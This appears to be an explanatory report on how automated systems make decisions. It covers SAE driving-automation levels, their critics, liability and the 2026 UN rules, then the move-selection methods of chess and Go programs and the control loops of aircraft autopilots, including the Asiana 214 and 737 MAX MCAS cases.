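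A vehicle's level of automation depends on how the finished system is meant to operate, even if someone sits in the driver's seat during testing. Betz and colleagues put a planned driverless lorry at Level 4 while companies were still testing such vehicles with safety drivers, because the finished service would have none. They rate the state of testing on a separate readiness scale from 1 to 9, where the lorry gets an estimated 6 and Waymo's commercial taxis get 9. A trained person may therefore watch a Level 4 prototype more closely than most owners watch a Level 2 car.

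The levels leave out the number and difficulty of the choices a system makes, which is the most important omission for judging autonomy. For example, a Level 4 shuttle that runs up and down a single street at 15 miles per hour can, at most moments, only carry on, slow down or stop. A Level 2 car crossing a city has to choose a lane, judge a gap in traffic and work out whether the van in front is parked. The Level 2 car therefore makes many more autonomous decisions. Its driver can veto each manoeuvre but does not choose it.

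Sheridan and Verplank's scale can distinguish between systems that SAE's levels group together. S&P Global, a consultancy that sells forecasts to carmakers, describes a BMW motorway assistant that changes lanes once the driver has confirmed the change by eye gaze, which is level 5 on their scale. United Nations rules for driver assistance also permit lane changes that the system starts by itself. These would be level 6 if the driver has time to object first, and level 7 if not. Both kinds of system are Level 2 under SAE's J3016.

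### Criticisms and rival schemes

Sheridan himself came to question how people use levels of automation. Canellas and Haga quote comments from 2018 in which he wrote that the levels were never meant to be "a prescription for designing automation". He gave NHTSA's categories for cars as a key example of levels unsuited to their context.

Canellas and Haga, who worked on automation in aviation and the military, concentrate on Level 2, which they criticise as the result of "leftover allocation", in which engineers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the driver without checking that a person can do the resulting job. The driver must watch a machine that seldom needs help and recognise unaided when it does. They cite research going back to the 1950s that people cannot monitor in this way for long, which experiments on takeovers test directly. They compare the driver to a member of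 a two-person team who may have to finish the work without notice and will take all the blame if it goes wrong, even though only the other member has seen the instructions.

SAE can fairly reply that J3016 describes designs without recommending any. Carmakers could have built supervised systems without any numbering, and the objection is to those systems. Still, giving a design a place in a numbered series can make it look like a normal step toward something better, and regulators have adopted the series. Some critics want to abandon the levels. Fernández Llorca cites the journalist Alex Roy, who argued in 2018 that the language of self-driving was too broken to fix and needed replacing.

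The US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, had reached a similar conclusion about military systems in 2012. *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* recommended abandoning levels of autonomy, arguing that they had not helped designers and encouraged people to treat autonomy as a fixed property of a whole machine. It proposed recording which mental tasks go to people and which to computers, at each phase of a mission and for each person involved, from the operator up to the commander. A single level for an airliner, for example, would be wrong for much of the flight, because the pilots normally fly the take-off by hand, let the automation hold the altitude while cruising, and may let it land the aircraft in fog. J3016 avoids part of this problem because its levels apply to a feature only while it is engaged.

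Other critics have kept categories but changed what they are about. In 2023 Amnon Shashua and Shai Shalev-Shwartz, who run the driving-technology company Mobileye, proposed sorting cars by whether the driver's eyes must be on the road, whether hands must be on the wheel, whether there is a driver at all, and whether the car must be able to bring itself to a safe stop. Warg, Thorsén and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Taxonomy for Automated Vehicles*, set out the four resulting categories:

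| Mobileye category | What the human does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Eyes-on, hands-on | Drives, with assistance | Adaptive cruise control |
| Eyes-on, hands-off | Supervises | A hands-free motorway assistant |
| Eyes-off, hands-off | Is present, and may have to help once the car has stopped | A motorway pilot that can always stop safely |
| No driver | Is absent, though a distant person may help | A driverless taxi |

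A buyer can tell from the names what to do with their eyes and hands, which is not clear from "conditional driving automation", SAE's name for Level 3. Shashua and Shalev-Shwartz also remove the distinction between Levels 3 and 4, which they consider unnecessary and liable to produce unsafe designs. In their scheme, any car that lets its driver look away must be able to stop safely if the driver never responds. A human may still have to help with something that isn't urgent, such as a police officer's signal that the stopped car cannot interpret.

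Philip Koopman, a safety engineer, has proposed four modes of operation, which Warg and colleagues also describe. He makes testing a separate mode, with a trained safety driver who expects the car to make mistakes. With current technology, he would have ordinary drivers supervise only lane keeping and speed control on motorways, because they have too little chance to correct a mistake when the car turns at a junction. A Level 2 system that drives through cities falls outside that limit, although J3016 covers it.

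Neither scheme describes the conditions in which a system works. Betz and colleagues therefore keep the SAE level and add a code for the country, the other road users, the type of road, the light and weather, the speed and any special requirement. Drive Pilot is Level 3 on German and American motorways without roadworks, in dry daylight, below 60 km/h, with a vehicle ahead and no glare. Waymo's San Francisco service is Level 4 on city streets and motorways, by day or night, in dry or wet weather but not in ice, snow or fog. Someone comparing the two learns far more from these conditions than from the levels. The code also showed that a Level 4 feature for motorways alone, without their exits and service areas, makes no sense, because it would have nowhere to take a sleeping passenger when it reached the end of its domain.

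Betz and colleagues keep the SAE levels, which they regard as a useful and well-established way to describe responsibility. Fernández Llorca defends them in much the same way. At Levels 1 and 2 the system assists the driver, at Level 3 the driver assists the system, and at Levels 4 and 5 the person is a passenger. A regulator would probably need a division this clear. *A Taxonomic Odyssey* by Kim, Novakazi and colleagues (2026) studied how drivers, manufacturers and policymakers use J3016. It found a mismatch between what the standard covers and what these groups need, but concluded that a clearly better replacement would be hard to devise. It is probably sensible to keep using the level to state who must watch and who must act, and to describe the conditions and the choices separately.

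Researchers have also adapted these scales to general AI agents, programs that carry out varied tasks such as booking travel or writing software. *Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, has six levels of autonomy, from no AI to an independent agent. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025), by Feng, McDonald and Zhang, has five, based on whether the user acts as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The idea of a user's role carries over well, and the approver is close to level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale. But an agent's level mainly describes how much permission its user has given it, because it lacks most of what gives an SAE level its meaning. J3016 covers a single task and lists its parts, and below Level 5 the maker has to define the conditions the feature was designed for. A general agent may go from reading email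 to deleting files within one request. It also has no reliable equivalent of stopping a car on the shoulder, because halting halfway through moving a company's records could leave them in a worse state than finishing or never starting.

### Liability and the retreat from Level 3

The boundary between Levels 2 and 3 has the largest practical consequences, because the driver's legal position can change there. Who is liable in a particular case depends on national law. SAE describes its roles as technical, not legal, and Fernández Llorca argues for shared responsibility at Level 3. S&P Global's statement that the manufacturer is liable at Level 3 and above is therefore too simple.

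A Level 2 classification does not necessarily protect the maker from liability. Walter Huang, an Apple engineer, died in March 2018 when his Tesla hit a motorway barrier in California. Tesla said the crash could only have happened if Huang was not paying attention. Canellas and Haga respond that an American court can hold a designer liable if scientists already knew that leaving out a particular precaution leads to that kind of accident. They conclude from the research on supervision that scientists did know this.

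Even so, a carmaker takes on less responsibility at Level 2, and it assigns the level itself. This gives carmakers a reason to add abilities to a system while still requiring the driver to supervise it. The industry calls such systems "Level 2+" or "L2++". J3016 has no such grades because its levels are discrete, so all of these systems are Level 2.

In 2026 the two German carmakers that had brought Level 3 to market were pulling back from it. BMW's head of development, Joachim Post, said in March that demand was too low to make it profitable. S&P Global reported that BMW was dropping its Level 3 system from that year's revised 7 Series, and expected Mercedes to drop Drive Pilot from its revised S-Class and EQS. Stellantis had already shelved its Level 3 programme in 2025. The BMW and Mercedes systems cost 6,000 to 7,000 euros and for years worked only in good weather on approved German motorways,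 at up to 60 km/h. Mercedes later raised its limit to 95 km/h, but the system still switched itself off too often for many customers.

Mercedes is putting its effort into MB.Drive Assist Pro, which helps with city and motorway driving under the driver's supervision. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, reports that it is to reach selected Californian cities in December 2026 through an early-access programme. The system is SAE level 2, whereas Drive Pilot was level 3, so the driver has more responsibility than before. The software also has more decisions to make, because Drive Pilot mostly followed another vehicle along a motorway, while a system that helps from one address to another has to deal with junctions, parked vans and pedestrians.

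China is tying more of its law to the levels. City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* describes two mandatory national standards, one for Level 2 from January 2027 and one for Levels 3 and 4 from July 2027. Manufacturers will bear some legal responsibility at Levels 3 and 4, and labels such as "L2.9" should lose their value as advertising. A crash in Jiangxi in October 2025, also described in the article, shows why the labels mattered. A car in assisted mode hit a broken-down lorry after its driver had kept both hands off the wheel for about 13 seconds, and three members of a family died. Investigators named over-reliance on the system and distraction as the main causes.

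### The United Nations regulations of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 a United Nations forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems. They consist of two parallel texts, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith (2026) explain in *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* that both cover Levels 3 to 5. Supervised systems come under a separate regulation, so here too the important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3.

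A system must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". The manufacturer must show this in a safety case, a documented argument with evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and must report serious events after the cars go on sale. The rules assume that the software does not change how it drives by learning in the car. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) records that the drafters relied more on the safety case, in-service monitoring and audits of the manufacturer's safety management than on fixed pass-or-fail tests.

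Neither text binds carmakers yet. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the rules should enter into force in about a month, but Regulation No. 185 will take longer. The United Nations (2026) sent it as a draft to the member countries of the relevant treaty on 30 July. It will count as adopted at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object. It would then enter into force at once, except in countries that had objected or chosen to delay it. The treaty's members include the European Union, Japan and South Korea, and a vehicle approved in one participating country can be sold in the others.

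Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is a shared technical standard under a different treaty, whose members include the United States, Canada and China. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), after adoption each country is expected to begin the process of incorporating some or all of the text into its own rules, and a country that decides it cannot must explain why in writing. The regulation does not legally bind American carmakers unless the United States completes that process.

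## How game-playing programs choose a move

Of the four kinds of system, it is easiest to trace how game-playing programs choose their actions, because nearly all of their work goes into choosing moves. Strong programs have used three designs: a search through possible moves with a scoring formula that people wrote, a search guided by a neural network (a kind of learned function), and a neural network with no search.

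### Minimax search in Deep Blue

IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match in 1997. Its designers, Murray Campbell, Joseph Hoane and Feng-hsiung Hsu, described it in a 2002 paper. It relied on minimax search. A minimax program lists its own legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its answers to those replies, and so on. At some depth it stops and scores every position it has reached. It then works back to the present, assuming that it will always pick the move with the highest score and that its opponent will always pick the one with the lowest. If the search stops after one move by each side, the rule is

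$$a^* = \arg\max_a \min_b v(s_{ab})$$

where $s_{ab}$ is the position after the program's move $a$ and the opponent's reply $b$, and $v$ is its score from the program's side.

Suppose the program has three moves and the opponent has two replies to each. Scores are in pawns, so +1 is about as good as having an extra pawn.

| Program's move | Score after reply 1 | Score after reply 2 | Guaranteed score |
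|---|---|---|---|
| Knight move | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Bishop takes pawn | +3.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Rook move | +0.1 | not needed | at most +0.1 |

The bishop capture could lead to the best score in the table, but only if the opponent makes a mistake. A good opponent will choose the reply that leads to −1.0. The knight move guarantees at least +0.3, so the program plays it.

The program could skip the last score because the first reply already limits the rook move to at most +0.1, which is worse than the knight move's +0.3. The other reply could only lower that score. This shortcut, called alpha-beta pruning, never changes the search's final score. How much work it saves depends on the order in which the program examines the moves. If the program had started with the rook move, it would have had to score all six positions. Programs therefore run a shallow search first to guess which moves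 to examine early in the deeper search.

The scores themselves came from people's knowledge of chess. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, describe the formula in Stockfish, an open-source program that won the 2016 computer championship, and note that Deep Blue's design was very similar. The formula was a weighted sum:

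$$v(s) = \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i(s)$$

Each $\phi_i$ measures one feature of the position, such as the safety of the king or the shape of the pawns, and $w_i$ sets how much that feature counts. The sum is unreliable in the middle of an exchange. If the search stops just after a queen has captured a defended pawn, the formula counts the extra pawn but not the imminent loss of the queen. Programs therefore follow captures and checks a little further before applying the formula.

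Deep Blue played some moves without searching. People had prepared an opening book, a list of positions with a move to play in each, and when the position was in the book the machine played that move immediately. Otherwise it consulted a larger collection built from grandmaster games, which gave some moves a bonus or a penalty based on factors such as how often grandmasters had played them. The search started with these bonuses and penalties but could still choose a move they did not favour. If a bonus was unusually large, Deep Blue could play the move without searching. A single game could therefore include moves that people had chosen in advance, moves they had encouraged and moves that nobody had considered.

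### Monte Carlo tree search in AlphaGo and AlphaZero

A handwritten formula works much less well for the board game Go, which has about $10^{170}$ possible board configurations (Google DeepMind, *AlphaGo*). Before DeepMind's program AlphaGo, the best Go programs played only as well as human amateurs. AlphaGo replaced the formula with two neural networks (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016, *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*). The policy network gives each move a probability of being the one to play, and the value network predicts who will win. AlphaGo learned first from thousands of expert games and then from games against versions of itself.

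Its successor AlphaZero used one network for both jobs and learned without human games. Starting from random play, it played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours on thousands of specialised chips. After each game, training adjusted the network to bring its predictions closer to the actual result and its move probabilities closer to those produced by its search.

Both programs use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of positions one simulation at a time. In AlphaZero, each simulation starts from the current position and follows moves through the tree until it reaches a position the search has not yet examined. The network evaluates that position, and the search adds it to the tree. The search then uses the evaluation to update the average value of each move along the path. During training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations before each move.

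At every position along the way, the search follows the move with the highest value of

$$Q + c\,P\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

- $Q$ is the average value of the positions that the search has reached through this move, here from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win.
- $P$ is the probability that the policy network gives the move before any search.
- $N$ is the number of visits so far to all the moves from this position together.
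- $n$ is the number of visits to this move.
- $c$ is a constant that sets how strongly the search favours moves it has hardly tried.

The part after the plus sign is a bonus for a move that the network rates highly but the search has rarely visited. It shrinks as $n$ grows, so the search results gradually outweigh the network's initial rating.

This example uses $c = 1.5$ and $N = 85$ and compares only two of the legal moves. Move A has $Q = 0.52$, $P = 0.6$ and 80 visits. Move B has $Q = 0.50$, $P = 0.1$ and 5 visits.

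$$\text{A: } 0.52 + 1.5 \times 0.6 \times \frac{\sqrt{85}}{81} \approx 0.62$$

$$\text{B: } 0.50 + 1.5 \times 0.1 \times \frac{\sqrt{85}}{6} \approx 0.73$$

The search tries B next, although A has the better average and the higher probability, because five visits give little evidence about B. If B's average stays at 0.50, the search returns to A after six more visits. If those visits raise B's average, the search stays with B longer.

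This rule only determines which moves the search examines. When the time is up, the program normally plays the move with the most visits, so if the search had stopped here, it would have played A. The visit count is more reliable than the average because a move with only a few visits can have a high average by chance. In its training games, AlphaZero instead picked moves at random in proportion to their visits, which gave it more varied games to learn from.

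Averaging also makes the search less sensitive to the network's mistakes. Silver and colleagues point out that errors tend to cancel out in an average, whereas minimax passes the largest error in a branch up to the top because it always uses the most extreme score. AlphaZero lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish, although it examined about 80,000 chess positions a second and Stockfish examined about 70 million.

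Stockfish, however, still uses alpha-beta search, a form of minimax, though a small neural network now scores the positions. According to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026), Stockfish had an Elo rating of 3652 on a list of chess programs in April 2026, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source version of AlphaZero, had 3444. A lead of 200 Elo points means an expected score of about 76 per cent. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a new network for Leela that added over 100 points at each time limit tested. Versions of Leela with such networks have won three online tournaments, including a knockout cup in which Leela beat Stockfish in the final.

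### Move 37

In March 2016 AlphaGo won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. Its 37th move in the second game became famous because it went against long-established ideas of good play. According to Google, AlphaGo had estimated the chance of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000. Lee had thought of AlphaGo as a machine that calculated probabilities, but after seeing the move he said, "Surely, AlphaGo is creative."

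People often cite the move as a sign of independent judgement, and there is a good case for this. Nobody at DeepMind chose it, and AlphaGo can hardly have copied it from its human examples if almost no human would have played it. The blog post *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* argues that the move must have had a very high value to outweigh such a low probability. As a rough illustration, the selection rule above with $P = 0.0001$ and $c = 1.5$ would give an untried move a bonus of only 0.15 even after a million visits to the other moves. The simulations that did try the move must have gone very well for the search to keep returning to it.

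The figure of 1 in 10,000 is weaker evidence than it sounds. It measures how unusual the move would be for a human, and a program that placed stones at random would often play moves just as unusual. Lee's 78th move in the fourth game, which helped him win, had the same estimated probability. It also isn't always clear at the time whether an unusual move is good. *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) describes an early AlphaGo move in the fifth game that looked like a mistake but could have been creative and effective. Chance may also have contributed to move 37, because AlphaGo sampled some moves at random in its simulations. The program might have played a different move if it had searched the position again.

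The designers had also built the search so that a move's good results could outweigh its low starting probability. AlphaGo was following its method when it departed from human habits, and its goal was still to win, as they had intended. Move 37 is good evidence that the program could evaluate Go moves independently of the people it had learned from, but it does not show that AlphaGo could evaluate anything else, such as whether winning was the right aim.

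### Learning the rules as well

AlphaZero still relied on people for the rules of chess, which it used to work out the position after each move in its tree, list the legal moves there and recognise the end of a game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, which learns a substitute for these rules.

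MuZero uses three learned functions. The first turns the recent board positions into an internal state, a set of numbers that need not look anything like a board. The next takes an internal state and a possible move, and predicts the following state and any immediate reward:

$$r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k)$$

Here $s^{k-1}$ is the state before the imagined move $a^k$, $s^k$ is the state after it, and $r^k$ is the reward. The last function gives the move probabilities and the expected result for each state. Monte Carlo tree search then runs as before, except that it moves from one predicted state to the next. Training optimizes the states only for predicting rewards, results and good moves. MuZero matched AlphaZero's strength at chess and slightly exceeded it at Go.

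MuZero learned to predict the effects of a game's rules but could not change them, and people still fixed much of how it worked. They set the reward at +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. They also gave the program a list of legal moves in the current position, so it could not choose an illegal one. It had no such list deeper in the search tree, where it learned to give almost no probability to moves that never occurred in its games. The designers chose 800 simulations a move, the structure of the network and a chess input covering the last 100 board positions, which helped the program predict draws. They also wrote the formula for $c$, which rises only from 1.25 to about 1.29 over 800 visits.

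### Programs that do not search

Another approach is to drop the search. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took 10 million human games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position. They trained a network with 270 million parameters to predict those estimates, about 15 billion in all. To choose a move, the program gets a prediction for every legal move and plays the one with the highest:

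$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_a \hat{Q}(s,a)$$

The chess network described by Ruoss and colleagues never works out an opponent's reply. It still had a rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess, which Ruoss and colleagues call grandmaster level, but only 2299 against other programs there. In *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski avoid the word "grandmaster" for such programs because nobody has tested them against people at slow tournament speeds. The only game record they found outside online blitz was a five-game exhibition against a player rated about 2100, which the network won 5–0, according to *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026).

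The program of Ruoss and colleagues also needed two handmade corrections. Its input was only the current position, so it couldn't detect when a move would produce the same position for the third time, which allows a draw. The researchers added a check that set such a move's winning chance to 50 per cent. The program also had trouble finishing won games, because a checkmate in three moves and one in five both counted as a certain win, and it could switch from one plan to another. If the program and Stockfish both scored all of its best five moves above 99 per cent, it played the one Stockfish had chosen by search.

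Human ideas about chess also influenced the network indirectly, even though the finished program contains no handwritten formula. The network learned from Stockfish's estimates, and Stockfish's own scoring network had learned from an earlier version that used human rules of thumb.

Later networks are stronger at playing without search. Monroe and colleagues' largest network is rated 2374 when it plays the move to which it gives the highest probability and 2466 when it scores the position after every legal move, compared with 2299 for the 2024 program. The first method needs about a fiftieth of the 2024 program's computation. Miłosz and colleagues trained a Leela network further by having it play itself without search. Its accuracy on chess puzzles rose from 93.9 to 94.9 per cent, and it played at least as well as before. When they trained a copy on puzzles alone, it improved more at puzzles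 but lost roughly 260 rating points in play.

A network may do something like looking ahead internally even when it is used without a search. Earlier research found that a Leela network represents future moves and uses them. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, examined what the same network would play if it stopped after each of its 15 layers. In thousands of puzzles the middle layers had the winning move, but the network finally chose a different, usually quieter one. When the researchers adjusted the network to counter its preference for safe play, it found the winning move in 71.7 per cent of these cases. No programmer had written this preference as a rule, so it took an experiment to measure it, whereas Deep Blue's programmers could look up how much king safety counted.

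### What the programs are free to decide

The five questions for judging a system have fairly clear answers for game-playing programs. Once out of its opening book, a program has great freedom in choosing moves, but it cannot change the objective or the legal actions, or decide whether to play.

The designers' choice of objective can change which move is best. AlphaZero's training counts a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. Suppose a safe move leads to a certain draw, and a risky one wins 45 per cent of the time and loses the rest. The risky move is worth $0.45 - 0.55 = -0.10$ on average, so the program should take the draw. If the designers instead counted a draw as a loss, the program should choose the risky move.

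A game-playing program chooses its move using search, a learned function or both, and normally nobody can veto it. When AlphaGo played in Seoul, a member of the DeepMind team placed its stones on the board, but only to carry out the moves it had chosen. A person can stop the game by turning the program off, but can't correct a move it has already played.

A learned program is less reliable than a search with the rules built in when it plays outside the conditions it was trained on. Chess960 is a variant that shuffles the pieces on the back row at the start but otherwise plays much like ordinary chess. According to *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025), the 270-million-parameter network drops towards amateur level in Chess960. It still produces a legal move every time, so a user would see no warning that it is working outside its training conditions.

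### Time limits and resignation

Whoever sets the time limit for a game largely decides how much a program can search, and can therefore affect the result without choosing a move. In a tournament that Ruoss and colleagues ran, a Leela network had a rating of 2292 when it played directly from its policy, and 2858 when it searched with 400 simulations a move. That difference implies an expected score of about 96 per cent for the version with search when the two play each other.

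How well a program plays also depends on who divides up its thinking time. Stockfish had a rating of 2711 when the researchers gave it 50 milliseconds for each legal move, and 2935 when they gave it 1.5 seconds for the whole position. The total time was about the same, since a position has roughly 30 legal moves, but with the whole 1.5 seconds to divide, the search could spend more time on promising moves. In their match, AlphaZero and Stockfish each had a fixed minute per move, so neither could save time on easy moves to use on hard ones. AlphaZero gained more from extra time than Stockfish did, so a much faster match might have gone differently.

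Resignation is similar. AlphaZero resigned when its estimated chance of winning fell to 5 per cent, and Stockfish when it had been the equivalent of nine pawns behind for ten moves in a row. The programs evaluated their own positions, but people decided when they should resign. If AlphaZero's estimate was right, resigning at 4 per cent would forfeit about one win in every 25 such games.

Ruoss and colleagues suggest that their program may have done better against humans than against other programs partly because humans tend to resign in hopeless positions. Other programs play on, so it had to deliver checkmate, and at that stage it tended to switch between plans. The researchers also suggest that ratings from the two groups of players may not be comparable, and that programs take more advantage of its occasional tactical mistakes.

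## How aircraft autopilots choose a control input

An ordinary autopilot only corrects errors and doesn't compare possible futures as a chess program does. But aircraft also carry systems that can act without the pilot or against the pilot's inputs, and one of them can choose an airport and land there.

### Attitude, altitude and route

An autopilot consists of feedback loops, one inside another. The innermost loop stabilises the aircraft's attitude, meaning its pitch (nose up or down) and its bank (wings tilted left or right). Gyroscopes measure the attitude many times a second, and the loop moves the elevator, or the ailerons on the wings, to bring the aircraft to the commanded attitude. This loop keeps the wings level in a gust, but on its own it would let the aircraft drift hundreds of feet from its altitude.

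The next loop out sets the attitude loop's target. Altitude hold turns an error in height into a pitch command, and heading hold turns an error in direction into a bank command. In an example with invented numbers, heading hold might command one degree of bank for each degree of heading error, up to a limit of 25. If the pilot selects a heading 90 degrees to the right, the aircraft banks 25 degrees and holds that bank until it is within 25 degrees of the new heading. Then it gradually levels its wings.

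The flight management system, a computer into which the crew enters the route as a list of points, runs the outermost loop. It calculates how far the aircraft is from the line between two points and commands a turn back towards it. It also calculates an economical speed from the cost index, a number the airline supplies to express the cost of time relative to the cost of fuel. Finding this speed is a small optimisation problem, so the system does more than hold a value, but the airline sets the trade-off and the crew chooses the route. If a thunderstorm lies across that route, the aircraft will fly into it unless the crew intervenes.

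### An altitude-hold example

The altitude-hold formula given earlier had a proportional term, for the present error, and a derivative term, for how fast the error is changing. Autopilots usually need an integral term too, which adds up past errors:

$$u = K_p\,e + K_i\int e\,dt + K_d\,\frac{de}{dt}$$

As before, $e$ is the altitude error and $u$ the change in pitch, with $K_p$ = 0.01 and $K_d$ = 0.02. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that the autopilot limits the command to 2 degrees in either direction. A downdraught has pushed the aircraft 300 feet below its selected altitude, and it is still sinking. Leaving out the integral term for now, the commands are:

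| Situation | Proportional term | Derivative term | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 feet low, sinking at 10 feet per second | +3.0° | +0.2° | +3.2°, cut to +2.0° |
| 100 feet low, climbing at 10 feet per second | +1.0° | −0.2° | +0.8° |
| 20 feet low, climbing at 2 feet per second | +0.2° | −0.04° | +0.16° |

The limit stops the autopilot from raising the nose so steeply that the aircraft loses too much speed. It also reduces the effect of a wrong altitude reading.

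The integral term corrects for a lasting disturbance. Suppose the aircraft enters steadily sinking air and needs 0.3 degrees more pitch to stay level. The proportional term only produces 0.3 degrees when the error is 30 feet, so without the integral term the aircraft would settle 30 feet too low. If $K_i$ is 0.0005 degrees per second for each foot of error, a 30-foot error adds 0.015 degrees every second. The error shrinks as the aircraft climbs back, and eventually the integral term supplies the whole 0.3 degrees with no error left.

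The integral term can cause trouble while the command is at its limit. If a strong downdraught held the aircraft 300 feet low for 20 seconds, the term would reach 3 degrees. It would still command a climb when the aircraft returned to its target altitude, so the aircraft would climb well above it. Engineers therefore usually stop the sum from growing while the command is at its limit.

### Thrust and automatic landing

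An aircraft's pitch and thrust both affect its height and speed, so the autopilot has to coordinate with the autothrottle, which moves the thrust levers. In altitude hold, the autopilot controls height with pitch, and the autothrottle controls speed with thrust. In a climb or descent to a new altitude, the autothrottle may instead set a fixed thrust, such as climb power or idle, while the autopilot controls speed by raising or lowering the nose. A pilot who loses track of this change may believe that the autothrottle is controlling the speed when it isn't.

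Automatic landing uses the same kind of loops with different targets. Radio beams from the runway show how far the aircraft is left or right of the approach path and how far above or below it. Near the ground, a radio altimeter measures the height precisely, and the system raises the nose and reduces thrust for touchdown.

An error near the ground leaves a pilot very little time to correct it, so automatic landing relies on redundant channels, which are separate computers doing the same calculation. With two channels, the system can detect a disagreement but can't identify the faulty one, so it typically disconnects and leaves the landing to the crew. With three, it can outvote a faulty channel. For example, if the channels calculate pitch commands of 1.1, 1.2 and 4.0 degrees, the system can use the middle value, 1.2, and continue the landing. The crew still chooses the runway and the approach.

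### How modes change

A mode determines which quantity each loop controls. The crew selects most modes by pressing buttons, but the autopilot changes some automatically. Suppose a pilot at 30,000 feet selects an altitude of 35,000 feet and a climb rate of 1,500 feet per minute. The autopilot holds that climb rate until the aircraft is close to the new altitude. It then switches to a capture mode, which gradually levels the aircraft off, and finally to altitude hold. The pilot requested the whole sequence, but the software timed each switch based on the aircraft's height and climb rate. A strip at the top of each pilot's main display shows the current modes.

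These automatic mode changes are the closest a plain autopilot comes to making a tactical decision, because they change the manoeuvre and not just the size of a correction. They barely qualify as autonomous decisions under the working definition, since engineers wrote down every condition and the mode that follows it. But a pilot can't consult that list during an approach, so a mode change can still surprise the pilot even when it is completely predictable to the designer.

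### Asiana Flight 214

This happened on 6 July 2013, when a Boeing 777 approaching San Francisco hit the seawall in front of the runway. Three of the 291 passengers died. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) adopted its full report, *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014), the following June. The NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214* describes the sequence of events.

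The aircraft was well above the normal approach path five nautical miles from the runway. To descend faster, the pilot flying selected a mode called flight level change. This mode takes the aircraft to whatever altitude the crew has set, which was 3,000 feet according to AIN's *Asiana 214*, an article from an aviation trade publication. The aircraft was already below that altitude, so it began to climb.

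The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This switched the autothrottle to HOLD, a mode in which it does not control airspeed. None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed. NTSB's *Operational Factors* notes that the pilot flying had not called out the original switch to flight level change mode, and AIN suggests that the instructor missed it because he was waiting for the right speed to extend the flaps further.

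At 500 feet above the airport, the airspeed was correct at 137 knots but falling rapidly. The thrust was still at idle, and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute when it needed about 700. The crew should have abandoned the approach because of the idle thrust and fast descent. The pilots noticed the low speed at about 200 feet but did not try to climb away until they were below 100 feet, when the aircraft could no longer do so.

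The crew could have unintentionally restored automatic speed control by following Asiana's procedure for a visual approach, which was to switch off both flight directors, the displays that guide a pilot's pitch and bank. AIN reports that if both had been off at the same time, the autothrottle would have reset and controlled the airspeed again. The crew never had both off together.

The NTSB listed the crew's mismanagement of the descent first among the probable causes, which also included the unintended deactivation of speed control, poor monitoring and the late attempt to climb away. It said a contributing factor was the complexity of the automation, which Boeing's manuals and Asiana's training had described inadequately. According to AirlineReporter (2014), 777 pilots already called the problem the "FLCH trap", after the label on the button. The equipment worked as designed throughout.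 The pilots could have overridden it at any time in the last minute or so, but they didn't know they needed to.

### Envelope protection and MCAS

A plain autopilot yields control when the pilot takes over, but flight envelope protection limits what the pilot can do. On fly-by-wire Airbus airliners, the pilot's sidestick sends signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. In normal operation, the computers prevent the aircraft from banking beyond 67 degrees and the wing from reaching the angle at which it stalls, however far the pilot moves the stick. Boeing's 777 makes the controls much heavier near the limits, but a pilot who applies enough force can exceed them.

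A firm limit lets a pilot facing a mountain pull fully back at once without risking a stall, while a soft limit lets the pilot override the computer if it is wrong. In 2008, the protection on a Qantas A330 twice pitched the nose down in cruise because of false readings of the angle at which air met the wing, and more than 100 people were injured. Airbus's computers turn off some protections when sensor readings are unreliable, as happened on Air France Flight 447 in 2009.

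The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX had much more authority than its sensor input justified. It lowered the nose when the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, was high. Boeing added it because the MAX's large engines changed how the aircraft handled near a stall. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the large surface at the tail, by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, but relied on a single angle of attack sensor, although the aircraft had two.

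Each MCAS activation was limited, but MCAS could start again five seconds after the pilot trimmed the nose back up. It could do this any number of times. A limit like the one in the altitude-hold example offers little protection if the system can keep repeating the command.

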